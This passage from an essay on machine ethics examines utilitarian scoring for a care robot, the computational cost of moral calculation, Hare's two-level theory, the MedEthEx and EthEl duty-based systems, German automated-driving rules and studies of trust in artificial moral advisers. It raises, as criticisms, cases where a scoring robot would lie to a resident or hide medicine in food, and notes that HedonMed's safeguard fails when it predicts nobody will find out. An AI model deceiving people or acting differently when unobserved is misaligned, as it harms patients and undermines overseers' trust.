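As with flattery, a utilitarian can blame the feedback rather than the theory, since distortion measures how far training falls short of the highest average welfare. But calculating distortion also requires comparing welfare between people. By using the same β for everybody, Gölz and colleagues in effect assume that two people who choose equally reliably have the same amount at stake. Someone who is in agony but too confused to choose consistently will look like someone who hardly cares. Collecting numerical ratings would avoid this, and Siththaranjan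 and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's utilities, rather than to their comparisons, does learn the average. But the developer would then have to decide whether one person's 8 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

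## How much calculation the score demands

Even if a builder has found a good measure of welfare and settled how to add it up, the care robot still has to do the calculation, which becomes very large when the robot plans several steps ahead. With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion sequences to score. A computer that scored a million sequences a second would need almost three hours to score them all, and about three million years if the plan had 20 steps.

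This count assumes that every action has one certain result. If each action has two possible results, ten steps allow about 10 trillion courses of events. If the results are certain but one other person also chooses among 10 actions at each step, there are 10²⁰.

The Andersons counted speed among a machine's advantages, but a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

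The robot can save a lot of work when different sequences of actions lead to the same situation, because it needs to evaluate that situation only once. With 100 possible situations, 10 actions and 10 steps, it computes 10,000 values instead of 10 billion. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of residents. If each resident's pain has 10 levels, there are 10,000 combinations for four residents and 10⁴⁰ for forty.

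### Which scoring problems are hard

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n², where doubling the size quadruples the work. If the work grows like 2ⁿ, adding one to n doubles it, and it soon becomes too much for any computer.

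*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies computational complexity theory to morality. The analysis begins with an agent that can instantly look up the value of any action or plan. Finding the best single action then takes one look-up per action. If each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities, the task is still easy, because the work is the number of actions times the number of outcomes per action.

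Plans are harder, because a plan's value may differ from the sum of its parts. A painkiller and a sedative may each help a resident but together stop her breathing. The agent therefore has to look up every combination, and every ordering if the order matters. These are the numbers of plans if the agent can perform each action at most once:

| Task | 10 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single action | 10 | 20 |
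| Best plan of one or two actions, in order | 100 | 400 |
| Best plan of any length, ignoring order | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Best plan of any length, in order | 9,864,100 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A real agent has to predict the values instead of looking them up. The Utilibot would have used a network of causes and effects, and calculating a probability in such a network, even approximately, is in general *NP-hard*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Stenseke assumes, as most computer scientists do, that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

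Planning with an incomplete view of the world is harder still. A robot that can't observe what residents feel faces a *PSPACE-complete* problem if it plans a limited number of steps ahead. Such problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the future has no fixed end, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

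Other people make the calculation harder. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unattended child may get into mischief. One robot caring for forty residents faces a similar problem because their conditions change while it is elsewhere. Finding the best way to divide its attention is at least as hard as any PSPACE problem. So is deciding whether it can achieve any reward above zero, which rules out any fast method with a guaranteed approximation. If the robot also models what others expect it to do, with four models of other agents at each of four levels, it must solve 256 of these planning problems.

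Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That conclusion is convincing for a machine that has to handle every possible case, but the results describe the worst cases of each problem. Four actions allow only 64 ordered plans, and probabilities are easy to calculate when the causes form a simple chain. A builder can also simplify a network until the calculation is manageable, but this may remove an important link, such as one between a new drug and falls. An exact score is therefore feasible in small or simply structured settings, but nobody can guarantee one for a building full of people.

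### Whether duties and virtues are cheaper

Following duties seems to take much less computation. To check whether a ten-step plan gives away a promised dose, the robot only has to read ten steps. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who compared ways of judging a given plan. The computation needed to check whether its acts or goals were wrong in themselves grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, while judging the plan by utilitarian standards was PSPACE-complete.

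This comparison favours duties that somebody has already made specific. To obey "Do not harm anyone", the robot must predict harm, so it needs the network of causes again. It could obey by doing nothing, but the residents would get no care. A duty to consider how everyone would like to be treated can also require a lot of computation. For two actions and 8 billion people with five preferences each, Stenseke counts 80 billion checks, even if the agent already knows all the preferences. Several formal logics for reasoning about obligations are intractable too, though a restricted one is fast. Stenseke therefore rejects the general claim that duty-based ethics is computationally simpler.

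Virtue ethics emphasises learning from experience, and a trained agent can respond almost at once. The cost moves to the training. In a standard model of learning, the number of examples an agent needs is

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the learning fails. If one of a million candidate rules is correct, about 1,840 examples give a 99% chance of learning a rule that errs at most 1% of the time. This guarantee requires later cases to resemble the examples, and finding a rule that fits them can itself be NP-hard. Somebody also has to label each example as brave or cowardly, kind or cruel, so the hardest moral questions may need answers before training begins.

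Every moral theory requires some calculation, but theories differ in when it must be done. With a specific duty or a trained disposition, most of it must be done in advance, whereas an exact score must be calculated while a resident is waiting for the dose.

### Spending a limited budget

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as a budgeting problem. An agent can spend its computing power on *breadth*, by representing more people and more of the links between them, or on *depth*, by looking further ahead. They propose a simple cost formula:

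cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here b is the number of people and links, H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and α and β set how much computation it takes to represent people and simulate steps. The exponent p is at least 1.

Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120. Four residents who all affect one another have six links between them, so b is 10 and the robot can look 11 steps ahead. Eight residents have 28 links, so b rises to 36 and the robot can look only 2 steps ahead. The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare many plans, so a real agent would probably look fewer steps ahead.

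Kanwal and colleagues then describe moral theories as ways of spending the budget:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Adds up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Excludes forbidden actions |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Looks for the strongest individual objection |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Relies on trained dispositions |
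| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Concentrates on close relationships |

They call these placements caricatures. They say act utilitarianism works best for large groups whose members have little effect on one another, because the agent can then add up the effects without tracing many interactions.

Their worked example concerns a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctioning the connector quickly reduces the spread of extreme views, but it also causes resentment that slowly reaches everybody. The welfare totals depend on how far ahead the moderator looks:

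| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead makes the wrong choice and loses about 0.32 in the long run. Considering too few actions can cause the same loss. If the program saves effort by treating the extremists and the connector as one unit, it can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers to show that these errors are possible, so we can't infer from the example how common they are.

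The framework is more useful for describing utilitarian agents than for comparing moral theories. It measures every theory's mistakes as lost welfare, so it treats a duty as a way of approximating a utilitarian total. A deontologist who thinks a promise matters in itself would reject that measure. The framework's placement of act utilitarianism is also debatable. A utilitarian cares about later welfare as well as about more people, and should choose whatever mix of breadth and depth loses the least welfare in each case.

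### Shortcuts and their errors

The simplest shortcut is to look only a few steps ahead, and a rescue robot in a later experiment looks just one step ahead. This shortcut typically misses delayed effects. The relief from the stretching exercise described earlier comes twenty steps after the pain, so a robot that looks ten steps ahead scores the exercise at −2 and never recommends it. Discounting gives later welfare less weight, but a short horizon leaves it out, so the score counts the immediate harms of prevention and rehabilitation without their later benefits.

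A builder can instead have the robot simulate a random sample of possible futures and average the results. This works well for common outcomes but can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose a drug usually brings 1 unit of relief but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 5,000 units. Its expected value is about −4, yet a sample of 100 futures has a 90% chance of containing no disaster and scoring the drug at +1. Stenseke mentions a method that quickly approximates probabilities in networks of causes, but it works only if none of the probabilities are extreme, such as close to zero. Many of the most important risks in medicine are too unlikely to meet that condition.

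*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting the first option that is good enough. The choice can then depend on the order in which the robot considers its options. In the dose example, KEEP scores 7.2 and SHARE scores 9.9. A robot that accepts anything above 7 will keep its promise if it considers KEEP first and break it if it considers SHARE first. With a threshold of 12, it would reject both and keep searching. It might then think of ringing the pharmacy, or the residents' pain might get worse while it searched. A utilitarian can say that the robot should stop when further search would lose more utility than it gains. But estimating that gain also takes calculation, and at some point the builder has to pick a limit without calculating it.

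Learned estimates are faster, because a trained network can score a situation without simulating what follows. They are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose value has been overestimated, as it did with users' ratings. Suppose ten treatments are each worth 5 and the estimates have random errors with a typical size of 1. The highest estimate will then average about 6.5. If the robot has much less information about one treatment than about the others, its estimate for that treatment will tend to have the largest error, and that treatment will be the one it is most likely to choose.

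Programs using learned estimates and sampling have beaten the best human players at Go, so approximate calculation can work extremely well. But Go, unlike a residential home, has fixed rules, a clear score and unlimited opportunities for harmless practice.

A rule of thumb, such as "give the dose to whoever you promised it to", needs almost no calculation when the robot acts. It fails in cases its designer didn't foresee, and the failures may go unnoticed if nobody compares the rule with alternatives. Stenseke calls trust in inherited rules "optimistic conservatism", because a rule that has worked well enough for years may still be worse than one nobody has tried.

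### Hare's two levels

Utilitarians can accept all these limits, because a standard for judging actions need not be a method for choosing them. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick presented their principle as such a standard. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea into a theory of two levels of moral thinking, in his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978) and his book *Moral Thinking* (1981).

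At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple principles, such as not stealing. At the *critical* level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, giving equal weight to each person's preferences. They also use critical thinking to choose their everyday principles, picking the ones that would do the most good if people adopted them. Hare illustrated the two levels with an archangel, who has unlimited knowledge and no bias and can always think critically, and a "prole", who has to rely on intuition. Real people are somewhere in between.

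*Two-level utilitarianism*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Hare thought critical thinking was necessary when principles conflict, when no principle applies, or when a case is so unusual that the principles may not suit it. Otherwise, people who are hurried, biased or poorly informed will usually do more good by following a tested rule than by trying to calculate.

Hare's two-level scheme suits a machine in some ways, because a builder could calculate at length before the robot starts work, test the resulting rules in simulation, and let the robot apply them in a fraction of a second. An imagined medical agent called HedonMed uses the scheme, and the philosopher Bauer has proposed a two-level utilitarian machine. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) argues that Bauer's proposal has difficulties over how human cognition relates to moral reasoning.

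### Letting the agent decide when to drop its rules

The robot saves time only if it can recognise an exception without computing the full score. Conflicts between rules are easy to detect but may happen constantly, and even ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would need critical thinking very frequently.

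The dose example is one of these conflicts. A robot with the rules "keep your promises" and "relieve as much pain as you can" can't follow both, so it moves to the critical level, calculates 9.9 against 7.2, and chooses SHARE. An agent with no rules would have done the same. Hare could answer that critical thinking should settle such conflicts in advance, by ranking the rules or making them more specific. That helps with conflicts the builder foresees.

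Unusual cases are harder to recognise, and an agent that trusts its own score may see too many of them. Suppose that breaking a promise would be better in 10 cases out of 1,000. Using its score, a robot identifies 9 of these, but it also wrongly decides to break 5% of the other 990 promises. It then breaks about 59 promises, 50 of them wrongly. This does more good than keeping every promise only if a justified breach gains more than about 5.5 times as much as an unjustified one loses. So even by utilitarian standards, an agent with a fairly accurate score can do better by following a good rule.

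The robot could do better by breaking a rule only when doing so scores much higher than following it, since small leads are more likely to come from errors. It would then break a promise to fetch tea if a resident had collapsed, but if the required margin were 5, it would keep its promise about the dose, because SHARE leads by only 2.7. This gives the rules some influence, but a large error in one estimate can still produce a large margin, and the robot would have to calculate the scores every time to check it.

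Even an accurate robot can lose the residents' trust by reconsidering its promises. *Two-level utilitarianism* reports the objection that Hare's theory weakens people's commitment to their principles, because they know that the principles are only useful guides. Similarly, if A learns that the robot reconsiders each promise when the time comes, the promise reassures A less, and A may ask a nurse for the dose instead. A careful calculation would include this loss of trust, but the loss builds up over many promises, so a robot with a short horizon would miss most of it.

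A builder can keep both of Hare's levels without letting the robot switch between them. The robot would follow fixed rules during its shift and call a person when the rules conflicted, and the builder would later use the records to revise the rules. The robot could still act quickly, and residents could rely on the rules. But if nobody answered the call, the robot would have to follow a default that might be wrong.

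## Where the highest score breaks a duty

A robot whose calculations are slow and often wrong may do better by following rules. But even if the care robot calculated instantly and every number in its table were correct, it would still break its promise to A, because SHARE produces more welfare. Anyone who thinks the robot should keep the promise is objecting to utilitarianism itself, and better sensors or a faster computer won't remove that objection.

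### Killing one person to save five

Suppose a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five other people. If every life has the same value, killing the patient scores four lives higher than letting the five die, but most people would call it murder.

People don't always object when an agent kills one person to save more. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, gave 1,008 people in Britain two kinds of dilemma. In cases such as redirecting poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person, 70% favoured the act that killed one, but only 42% did in cases such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. Redirecting the gas would save the patients even if the other room were empty, so the death is a side effect, whereas killing the baby is the means of saving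 everyone else.

Many people also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. This is a separate distinction, as the following cases show. In each, the agent saves five people and a sixth dies.

| What the agent does | Does it kill or let die? | Is the death a means or a side effect? | Lead over saving the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a scarce drug to five patients instead of one who needs all of it | Lets die | Side effect | 4 lives |
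| Redirects poisonous gas from five people to one | Kills | Side effect | 4 lives |
| Leaves a patient untreated in order to use the organs | Lets die | Means | 4 lives |
| Kills a patient in order to use the organs | Kills | Means | 4 lives |

The score is the same in every row, although almost everyone would accept the first act and reject the last. A builder can't fix this by choosing a different baseline, because the baseline cancels out when the agent compares totals. To tell these acts apart, the agent would need a record of what it did and why, as well as who survived.

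Utilitarians doubt that these distinctions matter morally, and they can be hard to draw for a robot. Suppose a robot brings a resident oxygen every hour for a month, then skips a delivery, and the resident dies. It is unclear whether the robot killed the resident or let the resident die. A builder could avoid the question by giving the robot a duty to finish the tasks it has taken on, but the score would then include something other than welfare.

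### Promises, desert and refusals

In the dose table, the promise affects the scores only through A's distress. If A has dementia and has forgotten the promise, the distress disappears, SHARE rises from 9.9 to 13.5, and its lead over KEEP grows from 2.7 to 6.3. The robot made the same promise in both cases, but A gets less protection from the scoring when A is less able to notice the breach.

The score can also favor deception. If the robot falsely told A that the dose was spoiled, and this halved A's distress, sharing and lying would score 11.7, more than either honest option. The score also ignores the cause of distress. If B had wrongly assumed the dose was for B and would be just as upset to go without it, B's mistake would count as much as A's promise.

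What people deserve, like what they have promised, depends on the past, which the score ignores. Suppose C stole a dose from A yesterday and both are in equal pain today. The score gives A no better claim to today's dose unless favouring A would discourage theft. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* describes a company that testifies falsely against a manager accused of fraud. She goes to prison, the media are satisfied and the share price rises. Her innocence affects the score only through its consequences, such as the risk that somebody will expose the lie.

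The highest-scoring action can also violate autonomy, a person's control over their own life. Anderson and colleagues describe a competent adult patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and understands the consequences. The drug is almost certain to cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. If welfare is pleasure, the pleasure from years of extra life will easily outweigh his distress at being treated against his will, and a robot could avoid causing that distress by hiding the antibiotic in his food.

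A score based on satisfied desires might favor respecting the patient's refusal, since obeying his religion may be what he wants most. But if he has a large family who desperately want him to live, their combined desires could outweigh his. Most medical ethicists would say the decision is his, however many relatives object.

### The Andersons turn to duties

Anderson and colleagues think a moral theory for machines should be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They accept that utilitarianism can meet all of these requirements except the last, because ethicists generally believe that it allows violations of individual rights. They therefore turned to the seven *prima facie duties* that the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930. An agent should try to satisfy each of these duties, but a stronger duty can override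 it.

| Duty | What it requires | Where its force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keep promises and agreements | The past |
| Reparation | Make up for wrongs you have done | The past |
| Gratitude | Return favours | The past |
| Justice | Treat people as they deserve, given their behaviour and rights | Mostly the past |
| Beneficence | Do as much good as you can | The future |
| Non-maleficence | Do as little harm as you can | The future |
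| Self-improvement | Develop your own abilities | The future |

The duties of beneficence and non-maleficence cover the same benefits and harms as the utilitarian sum, but keep them separate. Non-maleficence is the stronger duty, which explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

Ross gave no method for settling conflicts between duties, beyond telling people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring the duty on their side the most important. A bare list of duties can even be inconsistent, since one duty may support an act that another forbids. The team wanted a program to learn how the duties should be balanced.

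### How MedEthEx learned its rule

The program MedEthEx deals with a single type of dilemma. A patient has refused a recommended treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, provide benefit and respect autonomy. An ethicist rates each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

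Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A fully autonomous refusal must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be sufficiently free of both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and internal pressure, such as pain or irrational fear.

The team trained MedEthEx on four cases. The table lists the number for accepting the refusal first and the number for trying again second.

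| Treatment and reason for refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused on religious grounds | −2, +2 | −2, +2 | +2, −1 | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, refused because of false rumours | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, refused because the patient denies having cancer | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Try again |
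| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, refused because of depression | 0, 0 | −2, +2 | +1, −1 | Try again |

The program subtracts one option's numbers from the other's, duty by duty. For the antibiotic, accepting minus trying again gives −4 for harm, −4 for benefit and +3 for autonomy. The program also receives each case with the options swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical conditions covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. According to the conditions it found, one option is preferable to another if its advantage on the three duties meets every requirement in at least one row:

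| Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | at least 3 |
| at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or lose a large benefit. The rule was learned from four of the 18 possible cases of this type of dilemma, and it also gave the right answers in the other 14.

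The rule doesn't add up the numbers. If it did, it would get the antibiotic case wrong, because accepting the refusal totals −2 and trying again totals 3. No set of weights for the duties would get both this case and the chemotherapy case right. In the chemotherapy case, the options differ by 2 on every duty, so the weights for harm and benefit together must exceed the weight for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, three times the weight for autonomy must exceed four times the other two weights combined.

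A more flexible sum could match the rule. If harm counts double, and accepting a refusal adds an autonomy bonus of 3 when the refusal is partly autonomous and 13 when it is fully autonomous, the sum gives the right answer in all 18 cases. The largest possible advantage on harm and benefit is 12, so a bonus of 13 ensures that a fully autonomous refusal always wins. Nobody would arrive at that number by measuring how much patients enjoy making their own decisions.

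The Andersons also used the rule in EthEl, a prototype system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. A doctor enters when each dose is due, how much harm or lost benefit could result from missing it, and how soon that could happen. As that time approaches, the numbers for harm and benefit grow until, under the rule, EthEl reminds the patient or, if the patient keeps refusing, notifies someone. Unlike MedEthEx, which only gives advice, EthEl acts on its own conclusions.

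Both programs cover a narrow range of cases. MedEthEx never included forcing treatment on a patient as an option, so it can't determine whether a robot may hide the antibiotic in food. The answers counted as correct came from the work of two bioethicists and from the ethicist on the team, so the programs show that a machine can learn a rule from experts, but not that the experts are right.

### HedonMed, a utilitarian reply

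Comstock and Lucas, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, agree that a care robot should start with something like Ross's duties, but they expect a better-informed machine to do without those duties. Their imagined agent, HedonMed, would use Hare's two levels of moral thinking, following rules of thumb only until it could finish the full calculation.

HedonMed follows the principle that "the duty to respect autonomy is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed." It would usually respect patients' choices, because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. On rare occasions, when welfare required it, HedonMed would override a patient whom EthEl would obey.

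To defend the principle, Comstock and Lucas argue that no informed, reasonable person would accept a restriction of autonomy that was against the patient's best interests. This may be true, but it shows only that such restrictions are wrong. To justify HedonMed, they must also show the converse, that restrictions in the patient's interests are acceptable. The patient who refuses the antibiotic is a counterexample, because he is informed and rejects the restriction. Comstock and Lucas could call him unreasonable, but they would need a reason other than his disagreement with HedonMed's recommendation.

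It is also unclear what HedonMed would do with the last dose of painkiller. Comstock and Lucas say that an action is good enough if it makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness". Measured against an ordinary afternoon, KEEP passes this test and SHARE fails because it leaves A 3.6 worse off, so HedonMed should keep its promise. But they also say that a doctor following their theory would leave Paul in tolerable pain if Peter needed the medicine to survive, and they conclude that such agents will have only the duty "to produce the greatest good". By that standard, HedonMed should choose SHARE. Only the first test protects A, and it isn't part of ordinary utilitarianism.

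### Whether "needed exceptions" begs the question

The Andersons count it as an advantage of Ross's theory that it allows for "needed exceptions" to simpler principles. Comstock and Lucas reply that this may beg the question. We often make exceptions to the rule of doing the most good, but the dispute is about whether those exceptions are justified. If we credit theories for matching our intuitions, we can never favor one that challenges them.

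This criticism of the argument is fair. A utilitarian who thinks ethicists are wrong about the antibiotic won't change their mind on learning that MedEthEx agrees with the ethicists. Hooker and Kim, who favour duties, share the worry. They cite evidence that irrelevant details sway moral intuitions and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They also point out that a robot may have to act where ethicists disagree, since doing nothing is also a choice.

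But Comstock and Lucas rely on intuitions too. They assume that happiness is the only good and that everyone's happiness counts equally. They support the second assumption by noting that it is central to modern Western political thought. They would set HedonMed's initial values from expert judgements, and they ask where else anyone could begin. If a widely shared intuition can support equality, it is hard to see why another can't support a patient's right to refuse treatment. They could answer that general principles deserve more trust than reactions to particular cases, but they would need to argue for that.

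Comstock and Lucas also make the Andersons' view sound more rigid than it is. They describe prima facie duties as "unchanging" and "absolute", though Ross's duties give way to stronger ones and MedEthEx revises its rule when a new case contradicts it. They also explain EthEl's choices by adding up its numbers, the method that gives the wrong answer in the antibiotic case. Hooker and Kim similarly assume that scores are added when they object that, if 10,000 people benefit from violating one person's autonomy, the system would need to score the violation at −10,001. Under the learned rule, an advantage of 3 on autonomy wins however large the opposing benefits are.

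Hooker and Kim's more troubling objection is to the Andersons' assumption that EthEl violates a patient's autonomy by telling a supervisor about a missed dose. For Hooker and Kim, an agent violates autonomy only by interfering with what somebody plans to do, and a report doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. Even if the report led to a loss of privileges, they would see no violation as long as the patient had agreed to this in advance. Two machines that respect autonomy, each according to a different one of these views, could therefore treat the same patient differently.

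Neither side has shown that the other's moral theory is false. For a robot working today, the Andersons have the stronger case, because Comstock and Lucas accept that it should start with duties. The two sides still disagree about whether a machine should later be able to drop a duty because of its own calculations. A weakness in one of HedonMed's safeguards is a reason for caution. Comstock and Lucas say HedonMed would have a decisive reason not to recommend anything "wildly inhumane", because people would then switch it off, but that reason disappears whenever HedonMed predicts that nobody will find out.

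### How utilitarians defend the score

Utilitarians often reply that a correct calculation would include more harms, such as lost trust. Suppose that trusting the robot less lowers the welfare of B, C and D by one unit each. The score for SHARE then falls from 9.9 to 6.9, and the robot keeps its promise. This reply works in many ordinary cases, and a builder who leaves trust out of the score has made a mistake. But it fails when the breach stays secret or when A has forgotten the promise. It also seems to give the wrong reason for keeping the promise. If breaking the promise wrongs anybody, it wrongs A, but here the robot keeps it for the sake of B, C and D.

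Rule utilitarians apply the score to rules instead of single acts. They would choose the rule about promises that has the best results if all care robots follow it, and have the robot follow that rule even when breaking it would do more good. Critics call this irrational because the only point of the rule is to produce welfare, and in such cases following it produces less. If the rule instead makes an exception whenever breaking a promise does more good, it leads to the same choices as scoring each act.

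This objection is weaker for machines than for people. A builder chooses one policy for thousands of robots, and residents can find out what it is and plan around it. Any exception in the policy affects everyone who relies on it. But the rule with the best results may still be unfair. "Keep your promises, except to people who will forget them" might produce more welfare than an unconditional rule, especially if the people it disadvantages can't complain.

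Other utilitarians accept the verdict. In their view, our intuitions developed in a world where killing one person almost never saves five, so we shouldn't rely on them in an invented case where it certainly does. Many people would also accept some of the score's verdicts that break a duty. If the last dose would save Peter's life and only ease Paul's tolerable pain, few people would insist that the robot give it to Paul, even if it had promised him the dose. Ross would agree, since he held that one duty can override another.

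The verdict is much harder to accept in the surgeon's case. A philosopher can say that the killing would be right if the surgeon were certain to save five people and no one ever found out. Someone who builds that conclusion into a machine also has to trust the machine not to misidentify other cases as meeting those conditions.

### Breaking a duty once to prevent five breaches

Duties raise their own puzzle, which philosophers call the *paradox of constraints*. Suppose five other people will each commit a murder unless you commit one. If murder is so terrible, one murder seems better than five. Yet someone who believes in a strict duty not to kill will say you must not murder anyone, even though more people will then violate that duty.

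A utilitarian whose rule is to minimise breaches of duty can't be accused of ignoring duties, since breaches are all that count towards the score. The rule would also be easy to program. The promise-keeping robot described earlier followed it when it broke one promise to avoid breaking two later.

Defenders of duties usually answer that the duty to keep promises requires the robot to keep its own promises, not to pursue the goal of as much promise-keeping as possible. This explains why the robot needn't prevent other agents' breaches, but not why it can't break one promise now to avoid breaking two of its own later. A better answer is that the robot owes each promise to a particular person, who has a claim to what it promised. If the robot could break its promise to A whenever this reduced the total number of breaches, A's protection would depend on how many other promises were at stake.

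That answer describes what a duty is more than it proves that we have one. A utilitarian can ask why protection from being used should matter more than the lives of the other four people. The answer also becomes harder to defend as the numbers rise. Many people who would refuse to kill one person to save five would hesitate to refuse if the killing would save a million. If the duty gives way at some number, somebody has to choose that number, and the robot has to count lives again.

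People can also use threats to manipulate machines that minimise breaches, which is a practical reason not to build them. In one of Myers and Everett's dilemmas, an armed man has planted explosives in an office and offers to stop the explosion if an employee kills a colleague chosen at random. If people know that a machine will kill once to prevent five killings, anyone can make it kill by threatening to kill five people. They have less reason to make the threat if they know the machine will refuse. Utilitarians can accept this argument because it depends on the consequences of building such machines.

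### Automated cars in German law

Builders of automated cars have to make decisions before philosophers settle these questions. In Germany, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, drew up rules for unavoidable accidents. One rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another, so a car must not sacrifice one person to save several others. According to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE, the rules also prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and they put human life ahead of property.

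A score could comply with the ban on using personal features by giving every life the same value, but it would then have to ignore how many years each person has left. The ban on offsetting goes further and rules out comparing one life with five.

The commission did accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, provided that it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Before an accident, nobody knows whether they will be the one person killed or among the five saved, so a car that minimises deaths makes everybody safer. Many utilitarians would make the same argument, but the commission objects to sacrificing an identified person in an actual emergency.

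In 2021 Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1e requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The section doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims, so whether a car may swerve towards one person to avoid five depends on the rest of German law.

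### Whether people trust a utilitarian adviser

If people won't trust a machine that calculates the best action, it will do less good than it calculated. Myers and Everett tested people's trust in such advice in four experiments with 2,604 people in Britain. Participants read about a dilemma and then saw advice from either a human or an artificial adviser. A utilitarian adviser appealed to the greater good, while a non-utilitarian adviser said, for example, that killing is simply wrong. Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

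| Experiment | People | What the advice was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | Killing as a means or as a side effect | People trusted utilitarian advisers less when killing was a means, but not when it was a side effect |
| 2 | 1,030 | Killing as a means, or helping strangers instead of people close to you | People trusted utilitarian advisers less in both |
| 3a | 189 | Killing, with changed details | People trusted the adviser who always opposed killing most |
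| 3b | 377 | Killing, with changed details and an adviser who always favoured it | People again trusted the adviser who always opposed killing most |

In the second experiment, people trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones, by a standardised difference of 0.42. The researchers had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, which they considered small to medium. People also trusted artificial advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice, by 0.12 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second.

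Some of this distrust came from disagreement, since people trust advisers who share their opinions. When Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, the utilitarian's disadvantage disappeared for advice about helping strangers. For advice about killing as a means, it remained but was small, at 0.11 in the second experiment. In the first experiment, the adjustment also revealed a disadvantage where killing was a side effect. So people seem to distrust advisers who recommend killing for the greater good both because they think the advice is wrong and because of what it suggests about the adviser.

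Experiment 3b suggests that people also value firmness. One adviser opposed killing a colleague to save five people but approved of it to save about 1,000. Participants agreed with this adviser about as often as with the one who always opposed killing, yet trusted it less. When asked which of the four advisers was most likely to be a machine, 48.5% chose the one who always favoured killing.

It is less clear whether people hold utilitarian advice against machines in particular. In the second experiment, advice to kill as a means damaged trust in human advisers more than trust in artificial ones, perhaps because people expect machines to be utilitarian. By contrast, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, whose preference for human advisers was particularly strong when the advice was utilitarian.

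Distrust doesn't stop people from following the advice. In the 12-country study, participants moved their judgements towards the artificial adviser's recommendations, especially when the adviser appealed to duties. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of artificial and human advisers across four studies. People who first made a utilitarian choice in a dilemma about sacrificing someone were particularly likely to change it when the advice opposed it. These decisions were all hypothetical, and a resident who depends on a robot for painkillers may react more strongly to learning that it breaks promises when doing so scores higher.

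## Adding duties to a scoring agent

A builder may want the care robot to keep its promises and still weigh everyone's welfare. A *penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from an action's score if the action breaks a duty. A *strict ranking* compares actions by their duties first and uses the score only to break ties. A *filter* removes forbidden actions before the robot compares scores. In their review, Vishwanath and colleagues found many agents that receive extra reward for ethical acts and others that only lose reward for unethical ones. Some designers also required the agent to behave ethically during training.

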